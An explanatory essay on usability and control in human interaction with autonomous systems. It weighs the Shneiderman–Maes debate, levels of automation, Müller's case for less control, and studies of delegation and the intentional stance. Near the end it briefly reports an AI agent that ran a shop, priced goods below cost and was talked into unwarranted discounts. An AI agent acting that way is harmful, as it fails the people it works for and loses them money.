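# Human-computer interaction with highly autonomous systems: whether less direct control improves usability and collaboration

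## From operating a tool to working with an agent

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to make that use easier and safer. For most of its history, the field has treated the computer as a tool that carries out a user's command and then waits for the next one. A growing number of programs and robots instead keep working towards a goal while the user does something else. Autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues its goals without input from another agent, such as its user. As autonomy grows, the user usually gives up some direct control, meaning control over each step the system takes rather than over its goals or limits. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller argued in 2012 that better interaction outweighs this loss, while much of the field holds that users need to stay in control.

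*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) is the edited transcript of a debate between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes that still frames much of the subject. It discusses two programs for choosing films, one that the user operated directly and one that acted as an agent. The first, FilmFinder, came from Shneiderman's laboratory at the University of Maryland and displayed about 1,500 films as coloured points on a chart, with year along one axis and popularity along the other. The user dragged a slider to remove long films, pressed a button to keep only dramas, and zoomed in on recent years. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. The second, Firefly, was a web service from a company that Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, helped to found. It kept a record of each user's tastes and suggested films that the user had not asked about.

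With the sliders, the user searches, sees which films each move removes, and is responsible for the choice. The agent instead suggests a film, which the user accepts or rejects without seeing the films the program passed over. The user also may not know which past choices led to the suggestion. Responsibility for a bad suggestion is less clear, since the user did not make it and the programmer never saw it. This hardly matters for a film, but it matters much more when an agent handles money or medical records.

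### Direct manipulation and usability

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style of interface that already existed. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* lists three properties of this style. The objects and actions of interest stay on the screen, the user points or presses labelled buttons instead of typing a complex syntax, and each operation is small and quick, with an immediate effect that the user can reverse. In FilmFinder, the display updates within a tenth of a second, so someone who drags a slider too far sees the films vanish and drags it back. Because mistakes are so easy to undo, users can explore safely.

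Whether this kind of interface is better than another is a question about usability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines usability in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources used, such as time, effort and money. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. On this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product alone. The same film agent might be highly usable for someone with a free evening and nearly useless for an archivist who needs every western from 1939.

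Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction do not fully capture two things that matter for autonomous systems, which are how well users can recover from a failure and how well they and the system collaborate. A system can score well on all three measures in a trial where nothing goes wrong, but such a trial reveals little about what users could do if the system failed. Once a system acts on its own, users also spend some of their time waiting for it or working out what it is doing, and total completion time does not show how much.

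Researchers who build robots to work beside people have therefore developed measures of fluency, meaning how smoothly two partners coordinate their actions. *Evaluating Fluency* (Hoffman, 2019) analyses four objective measures: how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, how much of the time both are active, and the delay between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. When people watched videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task, the person's idle time and the delay correlated with the viewers' impressions of fluency, but the robot's idle time and the overlap in activity did not. Fluency can also differ from efficiency. In a construction task that Hoffman describes in *Human-Robot Teamwork*, participants preferred a robot that anticipated their next step, even though it made errors and the work went no faster.

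Collaboration with AI systems has a similar hidden cost, most of it in conversation. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured it in tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text. The user's own tokens count in full and the system's count half, because reading is usually faster than writing. Among completed travel-planning sessions in the top quality band, the cost ran from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a difference of about 70 times. A test that records only success would treat all of these sessions as equal. Imai and colleagues instead give each session a productivity score,

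P = z(Q) − z(C),

where Q is the quality of the result, C is the interaction cost, and z expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task.

When people and agents wrote summaries of related research, sessions that took more effort, measured in tokens, tended to produce better work (a rank correlation of 0.55), but in a data-visualization task the better sessions tended to be shorter. Sessions scored higher when the AI system asked its clarifying questions early and the user had less to repair afterwards. Users' own ratings could not reliably replace the score. Tokens are a crude measure of effort because they miss attention and mental strain, but the main findings held when the team counted turns or changed the weights. Few tests look at any of this, and according to *CollabBench* (2026), most game-based evaluations of AI agents still rely on efficiency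 measures such as game scores and success rates.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Shneiderman and Maes debated publicly twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI, the field's main conference. Maes argued for software agents, meaning programs that know an individual user's habits, take the initiative, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change. She avoided the term "autonomous agents", which she thought was even more problematic than "agent" alone.

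Shneiderman's first objection to agents was that they are unpredictable. If a system changes something unexpectedly, the user has to stop and find out what happened, and may not be able to predict the next change or undo the last. Shneiderman held that even occasional surprises discourage use, citing pilots who switch off their autopilots and owners of video recorders who doubt that they can program a recording. The video recorder is a weak example because it does not adapt to its user, and Maes used the same machine to show that ordinary people need help. Shneiderman also reported that users found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar house-hunting program, both of which use sliders, than by typing questions in natural language. This is a real comparison, but it did not test the sliders against an agent that had learned the user's tastes.

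Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. At CHI, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with that camera as they spoke, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the middle of the frame. Shneiderman later blamed himself for giving no instructions, the photographer as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design with poor feedback. He worried that talk of intelligent agents lets people hold the computer responsible, when the cause of a failure is always a programmer or an operator.

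He also argued that users want to feel that they did the job themselves, not "some magical agent". CHI 97's *Press Release* (1997) put this near the centre of the case for direct manipulation. He thought agents would miss things, too. When his laboratory plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, the chart showed odd lines that looked like a bug. They turned out to be groups of people the police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Nobody had thought to look for that pattern, so it is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to find it.

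Maes replied that direct manipulation was invented for conditions that no longer existed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, each where its user had put it. By 1997, people were using computers to reach the web, which was vast, unstructured and different every day, and no designer could chart all of it. The users had also changed, from professionals to untrained consumers. People had more and more to keep track of, and someone with too much to do has to delegate, which means handing over tasks with some discretion about how to do them. Maes said a better interface would not remove that need, just as a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine would not lead her to repair it herself.

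Maes accepted that this means giving up some control. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods for its users, haggling within limits they set. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until near the end of two months. Maes was content to leave such details to the agent if the job came out more or less right, but she insisted that "users must never feel out of control." They had to understand what the agent did and be able to bypass it. She also confined her claims to tasks in which an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she doubted that anyone could build agents that were always right. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, so the machine must behave predictably. He and Maes were largely describing different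 jobs, as she said herself.

Shneiderman and Maes nearly agreed on design. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and distinguished between the interface, which users want to be predictable and controllable, and the algorithms "below the table", which can adapt freely. A driver can start a car by turning the key without knowing that the engine is adjusting itself to the temperature. Shneiderman noticed that Firefly already worked this way, with its adaptive part behind an ordinary page of things to click. Maes imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent would highlight the regions of the chart most likely to interest the user. Horvitz later applied the same idea in Lookout, a system for scheduling and managing meetings that combined automated services with direct manipulation. Shneiderman returned to the question in 2020 with a framework that combines high automation with high human control.

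The two-level compromise works best when the user can ignore the lower level. Drivers don't want to question an engine controller's choices, but users would want to question some of the choices made by an agent that negotiates a sale. The debaters still differed over such agents because they disagreed about whether dealings between people are a good model for dealings with computers. Shneiderman firmly rejected that model and thought that lifelike agents mislead designers and deceive users. Maes agreed that the most successful agents had no face or character on the screen, but throughout her argument she compared the user's relationship with an agent to relationships with travel agents, car mechanics, students and personal assistants.

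### Neither tool nor person

A group of German designers and computer scientists later proposed a middle position. In *Otherware*, Hassenzahl and colleagues (2020) used the term "otherware" for autonomous systems that people meet as counterparts, although they are neither people nor animals. Dörrenbächer, Hassenzahl and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with a hammer in *Towards Designing Meaningful Relationships with Robots*. An ordinary hammer becomes an extension of the arm that swings it, which the philosopher Don Ihde calls an embodiment relation. Suppose instead that the owner wakes to find the hammer rearranging the family portraits in the living room, as instructed some time ago. It takes down the pictures of a great-aunt when the owner objects to them. Nobody would experience this hammer as part of their arm. Ihde calls this an alterity relation, in which the technology is something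 other than oneself.

Direct manipulation treats software as a tool, like a hammer. In *Otherware needs Otherness*, Laschke, Neuhaus and colleagues point out that most approaches to interface design aim at embodiment, trying to make the technology disappear in use, so they offer little guidance for designing a chatbot or a household robot. Designers have mostly filled the gap by copying people or pets. Laschke and colleagues object that these copies can reinforce gender stereotypes and that machines with pretended emotions can be disturbing. Copying also fails to use what machines do better, such as being endlessly patient. This view supports Maes's claim that users deal with a counterpart, but agrees with Shneiderman that the counterpart shouldn't be modeled on a human.

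The evidence on how people respond is mixed. Dörrenbächer and colleagues compare two studies of households with a robot vacuum cleaner. In one, owners often named the robot and talked to it. In the other, which followed nine households for six months, almost nobody did, though one woman worried that her robot would lack attention while she was on holiday. Otherware is a design proposal, and its supporters concede that it does not suit everything. Laschke and colleagues admit, for example, that a switch could replace a voice assistant for turning on the light.

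### From the agents of 1997 to AI agents

An AI agent now means an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The agents of 1997 shared the name and much of the purpose, but Firefly could only recommend and Kasbah could only buy and sell. The agents in the travel-planning sessions that Imai and colleagues studied could search databases, edit a shared document and execute code, and the same agent can plan a holiday or work on a spreadsheet. Instructions have also become looser. A seller on Kasbah had to state a price, a floor and a deadline, whereas the user of an AI agent can ask for "a nice week in Portugal" and let the agent decide what that means or ask. Agents also work for long enough that researchers now rate them by the length of the tasks they can complete alone.

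In professional work, people mix the two styles. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows such as an architect's, describes people who move back and forth between agents and specialist software, and who differ in when and how they bring an agent in. Sometimes the agent leads, as in the experiment in *Human Tool* (2026), where it divided up the work, tracked progress and asked the person for judgment when needed. Accuracy on a planning task rose from 72.66 to 86.72, mental effort on a creative task fell, and participants rated the system's usability higher on both. Users did not resent the arrangement in these tasks, though Shneiderman would have expected them to. The results do not settle his point about responsibility, however. Maes had limited her case to errors with minor consequences, and an agent that sends messages or changes files can make mistakes that the user discovers late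 and cannot easily undo.

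## The argument that less control makes interaction better

Maes defended delegation for jobs in which a mistake does little harm, and she insisted that users must never feel out of control. Müller makes the broader claim that people should give up the wish to control autonomous systems and interact with them instead, and that they will gain more than they lose. Müller (2011), in *Interaction and Resistance*, urged designers to build systems that resist their users. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, explained what this implies for control in a personal report on a meeting of European researchers in Groningen. Both papers are short and programmatic, and neither contains experiments. Müller described the earlier one as "a case of the blind talking about color", since he was a philosopher addressing specialists in human-computer interaction.

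Together, the papers contain an argument with six premises:

1. Nobody can fully anticipate a real environment, so a system that is to be useful there needs autonomy.
2. Autonomy is the pursuit of goals without another agent's input, so more autonomy means less control.
3. People interact well with agents whose goals they can read.
4. An agent's goals show through its resistance, meaning behaviour that pushes against the user's own actions or intentions.
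5. Such interaction is easier than technical control, because people already have a lifetime of practice at it.
6. These gains outweigh the losses.

Müller illustrates premises 3 and 4 with two people who meet in a narrow corridor. It is easier to get past someone who clearly holds a course than someone who keeps trying to step out of the way. Experiments can test whether machines can show their goals like this. The other premises are more open to argument, and most of the dispute with the rest of the field is about premise 2.

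### Environments that nobody can foresee

Programmers have traditionally tried to anticipate what a machine's sensors will pick up and to supply a response for each case. At the extreme, the machine is a lookup table, with possible states of the world in one column and actions in the other. This can work in a factory, where engineers control the surroundings, but it fails when the machine encounters something that is not in the table. Müller concludes that a machine in the real world has to act without a programmed response for each case.

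Müller plots the complexity of the task on the horizontal axis and the complexity of the environment on the vertical one. Classical robots lie near the bottom, because they carry out increasingly complex tasks in simple surroundings. Animals lie higher up and further to the left. A cockroach, for example, does simple things in a complex environment, such as a kitchen full of people. Humans do fairly well on both axes. The plot contains no measurements, but it separates two kinds of difficulty that are easy to confuse. Müller wants artificial systems to handle more complex environments, and he thinks this requires autonomy. His example is the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. No robot of the time could deal with the inside of the reactor unless someone could specify in advance what it was like.

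The example shows that such a robot cannot rely on a script from its maker, but an operator watching through a camera can still help it by responding to things the maker never foresaw. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers remotely operated underwater vehicles, which also face surroundings nobody can specify in advance. Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for the job, so they proposed that people assign tasks to a partly automated one and monitor it.

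Computers have improved greatly since 1978, but unfamiliar surroundings are still a reason to keep people involved. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, observed that a program can work very well in the conditions its designers had in mind and fail badly when circumstances change. Nobody can be sure where those conditions end in an environment that can't be foreseen.

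The case for autonomy is strongest where the user cannot respond in time. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft because signals to and from Earth take too long for people to handle urgent problems. An airbag must also act without its user, but because of the speed required rather than an unfamiliar environment. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form than Müller needs. A useful system must often act without a script from its maker, but it must act without its user's input only when the user cannot respond in time or, as Maes argued, has too much else to do.

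### Autonomy and control on a single scale

Müller points out that no system is free of outside causes, so he defines autonomy as a relation. An agent X is autonomous from another agent Y to the extent that X "pursues its goals without input from Y".

On this definition, autonomy is a matter of degree, and a system can have more of it in some respects than in others. A delivery robot might find its own way but wait for someone to tell it where to go. The degree also depends on who the other agent is, so a program could be highly autonomous from its user but much less so from the company that runs it. Needing a particular cave to live in does not make an animal less autonomous, because the cave is not an agent. Müller also rejects the common view that a system is autonomous only to the degree that it sets its own goals. People change their goals based on higher-order goals, so he treats goal-setting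 as a further degree of autonomy.

Müller takes premise 2 to follow directly from this definition. Engineers had long assumed something similar. Sheridan and Verplank's report contained a list of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, and most later authors reproduce it in a simplified form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person |
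| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

Suppose an airline cancels a flight. At level 3, a travel program shows the passenger three replacements. At level 5 it books one after the passenger approves, at level 6 it books one in ten minutes unless the passenger objects, and at level 7 it books one without asking and sends the ticket. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, describes such levels in the usual way, as "the division of control between the human and the automation". On this view, the person loses any control that the machine gains.

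*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refines this picture by distinguishing four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each runs on its own scale from manual to automatic. A hospital monitor, for example, might collect and analyse a patient's readings automatically but leave every treatment decision to the doctor, so a single overall level of automation would tell us little about it. Within each function, though, giving the machine more control still leaves the person with less.

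Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the original table restricted the ten levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied them to whole systems and teams. The original table also included the person's role, such as asking for options and approving an action, alongside the computer's, while the simplified list describes only the computer. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

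Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that only fetches options ranks low. But if it filters them, and the person has no other way to learn what exists, it may influence the outcome more than a computer that picks from a list the person has seen. Users of Firefly were in roughly this position, since they never saw the films it passed over. Bradshaw and colleagues report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over levels. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer.

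These are good reasons not to give a whole system one number. But the trade-off remains within a single decision, because when the program chooses the replacement flight, the passenger doesn't choose it.

### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects the trade-off between automation and human control. He argues that putting the two on a single scale led designers to think they must choose between them, and he admits that one of his own textbooks repeated this idea. He instead charts automation on one axis and human control on the other. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Playing the piano and baking combine high human control with little automation because people want to do these things themselves. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. For complex and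 poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designs that are high on both. He therefore sees unpredictable conditions as a reason for more human control as well as more automation, which is the opposite of Müller's conclusion.

His examples are mostly familiar products. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews it, and can touch the screen to move the focus. A passenger in a lift presses a button, sees it light up and watches the floor numbers change, while the machinery keeps the doors shut between floors and coordinates several lifts.

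The most detailed example is a device that gives painkillers to hospital patients. Shneiderman imagines four versions:

- With little automation and little human control, a drip delivers a fixed amount.
- With more automation but little human control, a machine varies the dose according to the time of day and readings from sensors, although the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
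- With high human control and little automation, the patient squeezes a trigger to control the dose and its frequency, and a lock blocks further doses for six to ten minutes.
- With a high degree of both, the patient squeezes the trigger to ask for relief, the machine works out a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease, and a control centre watches over hundreds of such devices.

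Shneiderman also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. An oven that let its owner open the door during self-cleaning, at over 600 degrees Fahrenheit, would give people too much control.

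Shneiderman proposes the framework and illustrates it with well-chosen examples, but he reports no experiment in which moving a design up the chart improved its results. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, without which a product's position on the chart is a matter of judgment.

### Two meanings of control

Shneiderman and Müller mean different things by control, as another of Shneiderman's examples, the thermostat, shows. A resident sets it to 20 degrees, and it turns the heating on and off by itself for weeks. It is highly autonomous by Müller's definition, because it pursues its goal with almost no input. Human control is also high by Shneiderman's, because the resident chose the goal, can see whether the room is warming up and can change the setting at any time. Both descriptions are correct, because the resident no longer controls the boiler directly but still controls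 the temperature.

The trade-off reappears in individual decisions. In the simpler version of the painkiller device with a trigger, the patient controls the dose within safety limits. In the version Shneiderman prefers, the machine sets the dose. He rates human control as high in both, but in the second the patient loses direct control over how much of the drug to take, though a patient in pain may well be glad of that.

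Shneiderman also mentions surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. These robots increase both automation and direct control. But they follow the surgeon's movements instead of pursuing a goal independently, so they have a lot of automation and very little autonomy. The example refutes the claim that more automation means less control, which is not quite what Müller said.

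Müller's own definition is also ambiguous, because "input" can mean either help or orders. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A large team of engineers closely directed NASA's early Mars rovers, even though the rovers could do more on their own, because a failure would have been so costly. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, people trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than it can handle, and waste its abilities when they give it less.

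This distinction exposes the largest gap in Müller's argument. Premise 1 shows at most that a system in an unpredictable place needs self-sufficiency. Premise 2 is true by definition only of self-directedness, and neither paper shows that a system must be self-directed to be self-sufficient. A rescue robot could be able to search a collapsed building alone and still turn back as soon as its operator told it to.

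### Interdependence instead of autonomy

Johnson and colleagues think designers should stop organising their work around autonomy. Their approach, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other. In their account, a computer that selects an action and waits for approval needs information about the person's preferences and any limits on what it may do. To approve the action sensibly, the person needs the computer's reasons and some idea of its confidence.

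Some of these dependencies are hard constraints, since the action cannot start without approval. Others are soft, which means the work can go ahead without them but goes better with them. People support soft dependencies when they mention that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies separate great teams from good ones, although this is an observation and not an experimental result.

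Suppose a designer lets the computer gather options and then select one without waiting for a request. On the ten-level scale, this is just a step up. In coactive design, the change has two separate effects, because the person can no longer direct the choice and no longer sees the options. The designer could fix the second by displaying the options anyway. The loss of direct control that Müller describes therefore comes with other, avoidable losses.

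Like Müller, Johnson and colleagues take their model from the way people deal with each other. They reach a different conclusion about autonomy because partners in a joint activity give up some of their independence to coordinate. A brilliant colleague who had no idea how to work with others would fit in poorly anywhere. Shneiderman rejects the comparison and insists that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", much as he rejected Maes's comparisons with travel agents and assistants. Designers can use the method without settling this disagreement, because they can list what a person and a program need from each other without thinking of the program as a colleague.

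### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The idea of meaningful human control separates control from giving commands even more completely. It arose in debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for what a weapon did. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature and ignores the humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and the effects it may have.

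A car that slows down near a playground could satisfy both conditions even if nobody touched the brake. A person can also be formally in charge without having control in this sense. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car whose maker advertises that it can complete a whole trip by itself. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. One of the four design properties they propose is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The car would probably lack this property once the driver had spent an hour watching it drive itself. The other properties are a clear account of where the system ought to operate, compatible human and machine representations of the situation, and explicit links between the system's actions and people who know that they are responsible.

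On this account, more autonomy doesn't necessarily reduce the kind of control that matters morally. But the person whose understanding counts may be an engineer rather than the user, so a system could satisfy both conditions while leaving its user unable to change anything. The account is therefore more useful for questions of responsibility than for questions of usability. It is also hard to apply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the concept poorly defined, and they also ask how a designer should decide which people are relevant.

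### What people want to hand over

If control were a single quantity, people who wanted an AI agent to do more of a task would want to be less involved themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 289 US adults who had used AI made 2,601 judgments about 45 tasks, from booking travel to getting support in emotional distress. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each area of life. People wanted to hand over the most in travel and the least in mental health, averaging 2.40 and 1.51 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

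Wheeler and colleagues asked separately about execution (how much of the task the AI should do), collaboration (how much the person and the AI would have to work together) and leadership (how far the AI should direct the work). After they adjusted for trust and other factors, collaboration had no detectable relationship with execution. Each extra point on the five-point collaboration scale was associated with a change of only 0.012 points in how much people wanted to hand over (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.051). Leadership fitted a single scale with execution better, since people who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more, by 0.20 points for each point of leadership. However, the collaboration result is limited because people were asked how much collaboration the task would need, not how much they would like.

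The study's fourth dimension, authority, concerns who can approve or override important actions, and was assessed from written answers rather than a rating. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, 66.2% asked it to help or work alongside the person, and 25.6% asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep the final say. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or override for the person. Others may have taken this for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. All the scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers show how people think about delegation, not how they would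 feel after an agent made a mistake.

Premise 2 holds in a narrow version: the more of a given decision a system makes without the user's input, the less direct control the user has over that decision. The broad version, in which more autonomy means less control of every kind, is false, as a thermostat shows. A user can hand over many decisions and still set the goal, limit what the system may do, and stop it. The user has these forms of control only if they know about them and can use them in time, a condition that did not hold for the pilots of the 737 MAX. The user also has less of this control if the system can choose its own goals, which is possible under Müller's definition of autonomy.

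### Whether practice makes interaction easier

Müller draws on psychology to support premise 5, that interaction is easier than technical control. At around four, children begin to understand that other people can have beliefs different from their own. Adults readily extend this way of thinking to things without minds, as when they say that a car "wants" to go left or form a personal relationship with a navigation system's voice. Müller wants designers to exploit this habit.

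The habit shows that people easily attribute goals to machines, but not that they attribute the right ones. A car that pulls to the left may have a badly aligned wheel, and thinking about what the car wants will not help the driver fix it. Müller also never says which kind of technical control he means. Some is difficult, such as running a power station, and some is easy, such as pressing a lift button. One of his own examples of good design, a list that keeps scrolling after a push as if it had weight, is direct manipulation, which involves no agent.

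Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested the effect of changing only an agent's autonomy. Each of 24 students played a computer game with a software agent, working together to find coloured blocks scattered around nine rooms and deliver them in a given order. The players could not see each other and could see only the blocks in their current room. Every student played with four versions of the agent. The least autonomous needed an instruction for every move, and the second combined several moves into one command. The third could search for a colour or deliver it on request, deciding for itself where to look. The most autonomous needed only one command to pursue the whole goal and chose which block to go for. No version of the agent made mistakes.

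As autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with, but they also found it harder to tell what it was doing and would do next. Completion times did not differ significantly. Coordination suffered with the most autonomous agent. The student and the agent spent more time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often. The students preferred the version that searched and delivered on request, which one described as "automatic, but still have control". Sixty-three percent thought it performed best, compared with 17% for the most autonomous version.

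More autonomy therefore reduced effort without improving performance, and the students were most satisfied at a level of autonomy below the highest. Müller could fairly reply that they had no way to tell what the agent's goals were. The agent reported only that it had finished a task, because Johnson and colleagues had deliberately left out anything else that would help the players coordinate. The experiment is evidence against the idea that autonomy alone makes interaction better, but not against the idea that an autonomous agent would do so if people could tell what its goals were. It also did not test how well people recover from an agent's failures, since this one never failed.

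### Whether the gains outweigh the losses

Müller concedes that autonomy could make a system perform worse and make undesired behaviour harder to avoid, partly because the system is less predictable. He weighs this against one gain, that people become better at interacting with the system, and "would suggest" that the gain is greater. He offers no way to compare the two and no case in which someone has done so.

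The answer surely depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Shneiderman distinguishes three kinds of system. Systems that recommend films or restaurants usually do little harm when they are wrong. Medical, legal and financial systems can do more, but people may still have time to question their advice. Cars and pacemakers have to act quickly and may do irreversible damage. Müller's conclusion is plausible for a film recommender, but for a car it would need much stronger evidence than ease of interaction. The narrow version of premise 2 helps him a little. If users can give up direct control while keeping control over goals and limits, they have less to lose, and a modest improvement in interaction might be enough to justify the change.

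A system can also be easy to interact with and still leave people short of their goals. The danger is greatest when the system's goals differ from the user's. Müller's ideal collaborator takes the initiative, prevents mistakes and remembers what the user forgets, so it evidently shares the user's goals. But his definition of autonomy covers any system that pursues its own goals, whoever benefits. Customers can easily tell what a salesperson on commission is after, for example, and even those with years of practice dealing with salespeople can still buy the wrong thing.

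A system can even be too easy to deal with. Wheeler and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month, priced some goods below cost and let people talk it into discounts it had no reason to give. Its customers needed no technical skill to get what they wanted, and the shop lost money as a result.

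## Reading a machine's goals and meeting its resistance

The shop's agent was easy to deal with partly because it resisted so little. Müller would count that as a fault, since he argues that people interact well with agents whose goals they can read, and that an agent's resistance makes its goals readable. These two claims need separate tests, because a robot can show where it is heading without getting in anyone's way, and a jammed door resists without having a goal.

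### The intentional stance

Reading goals into a thing means taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), and *True Believers* (1981) compares it with two other ways of predicting behaviour. The physical stance uses a thing's composition and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that a thing will do what its maker intended, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, its behaviour can be predicted only from physics, not from its design.

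An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess computer will not take a knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so, and its opponent can predict this without having seen any of the program's code. Dennett also applies the stance to thermostats and even to lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground".

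*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is like inside. Dennett went further in 1981, arguing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Müller needs only the practical version, because he speaks of "as if" intentions. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement, but only someone who sees the purpose in a wink knows how to answer it. The practical questions are whether people see purposes in machines and whether they then predict the machines' behaviour correctly.

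People sometimes see purposes in robots. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. The average was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), but averages for single stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Among the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Participants only rated which of two ready-made explanations was more plausible, so the results can't show what they would have thought of unprompted.

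*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to other people. It also found that people's reports sometimes conflict with evidence from their behaviour or brain activity. For example, someone might deny that a robot wants anything but still react as though it did.

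Taking the stance accurately is harder. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, showed people videos of a robot pointing to whichever of two containers held a ball. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewer looked at in anticipation. With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm expected the robot to point to the old location, as a person would. With a transparent curtain, the 10 who looked at an arm were split four to six, so they did not agree on what the robot could see.

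Thellman and Ziemke then gave the robot the opposite of human vision, so it answered correctly after the blackout curtain and wrongly after the transparent one. Only 26% of viewers' predictions were right on the first trial, but between 64% and 75% were right on the next four. In a separate experiment, telling people beforehand what the robot could see and hear raised correct predictions from 44% to 63%, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 74 predictions. These samples are small, and the robot's vision was staged. Even so, the results suggest a limit to Müller's appeal to a lifetime of practice with people, because that practice misled viewers at first and a few minutes' experience with this robot improved their predictions.

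### Predictable and legible motion

The viewers in those experiments knew the robot's goal and had to guess what the robot knew. Researchers who study robot motion more often hide the goal and test how soon people can infer it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

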